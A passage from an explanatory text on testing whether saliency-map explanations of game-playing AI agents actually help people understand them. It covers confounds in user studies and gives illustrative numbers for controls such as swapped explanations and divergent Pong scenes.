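| Find the flawed agent | It happens to make that agent look worse | Swap the two agents' explanations |
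| Describe the strategy | It matches what people expect from the game | Use agents with unexpected goals |
| Predict the next move | It highlights something that moves with the real cause | Use scenes that separate the two |
| Solve the agent's task | It gives a good hint | Include cases where the agent is wrong |
| Rate trust or satisfaction | It looks clear and sensible | Compare the ratings with correct answers |

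In another task, Iyer and colleagues showed people a clip and asked whether a set of object saliency maps came from it. People were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they could also succeed with maps that were wrong about the agent. They would probably do better with the output of an edge detector, because an outline of every wall and ghost is easy to match to a clip, even though it contains no information about the agent. Adding maps from an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from recognising the scene.

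Swapping the agents' explanations would show how much people rely on them to identify a flawed agent. Suppose 90% of people choose correctly with the right explanations, but only 10% do with the swapped ones. They are then relying almost completely on the explanations, so they can judge the agents well only if the explanations are faithful. If 90% still choose correctly after the swap, they must be using something else, such as the videos.

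The earlier Pong example suggests a way to test whether a map helps people predict an agent's moves. Suppose the agent follows the opponent's paddle, but a false map highlights only the ball. The ball and that paddle are level in 95 of 100 ordinary scenes, so people who believe the map can still predict about 95% of the moves. The test would therefore use scenes where the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball moves away from it. People who believe the false map would usually be wrong in these scenes, while people with an accurate map could still predict correctly. The scenes must be similar enough to normal play that the agent responds in its usual way.

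Including the agent's mistakes in a study would help separate trust from understanding. Suppose chess players without a map accept 60% of a program's good moves and 30% of its bad ones. With a map, they accept 80% of the good moves and 50% of the bad ones. A study that used only good moves would show a gain of 20 points, but the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad moves is still 30 points. The map made the players more willing to trust the program without making them better at telling when it is wrong.
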